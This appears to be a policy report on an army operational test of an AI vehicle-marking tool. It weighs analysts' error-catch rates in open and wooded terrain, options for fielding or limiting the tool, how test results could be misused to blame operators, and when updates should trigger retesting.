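The army has finished its operational test of the marking tool. The 40 analysts, drawn at random from the units that will receive it, took the standard two-week course and then worked two eight-hour shifts in daylight, one over farmland and one over woodland. In the last hour of each shift, five of the tool's answers were wrong. To match the tool's normal error rates, the testers included 60 vehicles in that hour over farmland and 20 over woodland.

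| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught over open ground | 184 of 200 (92%) | 85% to 96% | At least 90%: met |
| Errors caught under trees | 22 of 200 (11%) | 6% to 19% | At least 90%: not met |
| Errors under trees sent on as "cannot tell" | 118 of 200 (59%) | 49% to 69% | None |
| Corrections delivered within one second | 998 of 1,000 (99.8%) | 99.3% to 99.9% | At least 99%: met |
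| Tasks and known faults with a named office | 46 of 47 (98%) | Complete count | 100%: not met |
| Felt responsibility, first hour to last hour (unproven scale, 1 to 7) | From 5.4 to 4.3 | Fall of 0.7 to 1.5 | Warning only |

The intervals for errors account for the correlation between the five results from each analyst, which the testers found to be 0.3 in the trial. The army had decided in advance that the observed catch rate had to reach 90%. If it had required 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90%, the tool would also have failed over open ground.

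The page should list the test conditions below the table: the software version, the length of the course and shift, the season, the terrain and the kinds of error. It should also list what the testers did not try, such as night, snow and an enemy who disguises vehicles. A busy official is more likely to read two lines on the same page than an appendix.

The "cannot tell" button has helped, but not enough, because analysts still confirmed 60 of the tool's 200 errors under trees. They also pressed the button for 57% of the tool's right answers there, so it doesn't separate good marks from bad ones. From how analysts use it, the commander mostly learns that the video is useless in woodland.

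### Five possible decisions

**Redesign** deals with the cause. Adding a second sensor that can see through leaves would take nine months and require another trial, but it is the only option here that could make the woodland duty fair.

More training is the cheapest response and therefore the most tempting. It could teach analysts to press "cannot tell" for marks they now confirm, but it can't teach them to see what the video doesn't show. An official who orders training for that purpose is blaming the analyst for a fault in the equipment.

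**Limits on use** would bar strikes that rely on the tool's marks in woodland. The army should build this limit into the software, which can use a map of tree cover to hide or grey out the marks there. If the army only adds a sentence to the manual, analysts will have to notice when a vehicle crosses the edge of a wood, and they will be blamed when they miss it.

**Accepting the risk** is appropriate for the errors that remain over open ground. For every 10,000 vehicles there, the tool will make about 833 errors and analysts will miss about 67 of them, or roughly 30 to 130 given the uncertainty in the catch rate. The official's signed acceptance should state these numbers, because "low residual risk" could be interpreted in many ways later. It should also state that occasional misses are expected and are not, on their own, evidence of carelessness.

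In an emergency, such as an attack through a forest that can't be observed any other way, a senior official might also accept the risk in woodland for a fixed period. The order should then relieve the analysts of the duty to catch those errors and make clear to the commander that nobody has verified the marks. The official can't accept the danger on behalf of civilians on the ground, so lawyers have to consider separately whether such strikes would be lawful.

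**Refusal** is right if the army expects to fight mainly in woodland, if it can't enforce the limit, or if nobody with the power to fix a known fault will sign for it. A programme office that expects approval whatever the test results has little reason to pay for the sensor.

The army's best choice is to field the tool over open ground, block its marks in woodland and order the second sensor. Before the first unit receives the tool, the programme office should also fill in the missing entry on who tells analysts about changes to the algorithm.

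Because the scale is unproven, the testers investigate the fall in felt responsibility by reviewing the recordings. They find that analysts spent less time on each mark towards the end of the shift but still caught most errors. The army adds a break before the last two hours and measures again after three months.

### How a good result can be used against the operator

Suppose an analyst later misses an error over open ground and a strike kills a civilian. A lawyer for the army might argue that analysts catch 92% of such errors, so this analyst must have been careless. But at that rate, an analyst who meets five errors an hour will miss an average of about three per eight-hour shift. Investigators may have good reason to question a miss, but the trial shows that competent analysts regularly miss errors.

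Investigators could also apply the result outside the conditions of the test. The 92% does not measure how an analyst performs at night, in the 11th hour of a shift, with an untested version of the tool. The programme office might treat a passed trial as proof that it had done everything it could, even though the same trial had revealed the problem in woodland.

Other misuses begin before an accident. A commander might ask for each analyst's catch rate and use it in promotions, although five errors are far too few to judge anyone. The army might also make analysts sign a list of known faults and treat the signature as acceptance of the risk, but an analyst who can't change the tool or refuse the shift doesn't accept the risk by signing.

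Several precautions would make these misuses harder:

- The test organisation, not the programme office, keeps the original report and sends it to investigators automatically after any serious incident.
- The report includes a dated statement of what an analyst can and cannot fairly answer for, which the army's lawyers have agreed to in advance.
- Analysts receive the one-page result, and an unclassified version exists for the lawyer who may have to defend one of them.
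- The testers remove names from individual scores before anyone in the chain of command sees them.
- The approval expires on a fixed date, or as soon as the tested conditions change.

These precautions can't bind a civilian court, and a determined ministry could ignore most of them, but they make it difficult to claim that nobody knew about a fault. This gives some officials a reason to avoid testing altogether, since a fault the army never measured can't appear in a report. The programme's test strategy should therefore require the tests and name the person who must explain any omission. If the Barrier Removal Board or its equivalent waives a test, the waiver should also name the person responsible, and investigators should receive it with the report.

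### When to test again

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when an approved autonomous weapon changes substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The army can use this list for the marking tool, though the directive wouldn't require a review of it. But the list leaves out changes to the people operating the system. When Uber removed the second crew member from its cars, the remaining operator's job changed greatly even though the software stayed much the same.

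| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Error rates in each terrain, and whether analysts can predict the new errors |
| New screen, button or alert | Correction times, interviews and catch rates |
| New task, such as marking people instead of vehicles | Everything, starting with the table of tasks |
| New theatre, season or sensor | Error rates and catch rates in the new conditions |
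| Longer shifts, fewer staff or a shorter course | Catch rates and workload at the end of a shift |
| New enemy tactics | Free play, then any scenario that it suggests |
| A serious incident, or a falling catch rate in service | The tests that bear on the suspected cause |

Repeating the whole operational test for every new model would be impractical, because with monthly updates it would take 9,216 hours a year, or about five people's full working time. A quick check for each update, with 12 analysts spending two hours each, would take 288 hours a year and could fit within the 30 days that the January strategy allows for new commercial models.

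The quick check has limited statistical power. If each analyst meets five errors, the results provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones. The check would reveal a fall in the catch rate from 92% to 60%, but could easily miss a fall to 85%. The army could combine the results of several checks if the versions make similar errors. It could also run the full test once a year or whenever a quick check gives cause for concern.

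Someone has to decide whether an update changes the tool enough to need the quick check. The developer knows most about the new version but also has the most to gain from calling the change minor. The army could set the rule in advance, for example by requiring the check for any update that changes more than 2% of the tool's answers on a fixed set of clips. An update that changes fewer answers can still be dangerous if the changes all involve civilian lorries, so the testers should look at which answers changed as well as how many. Analysts can keep using the old version until the check is complete.
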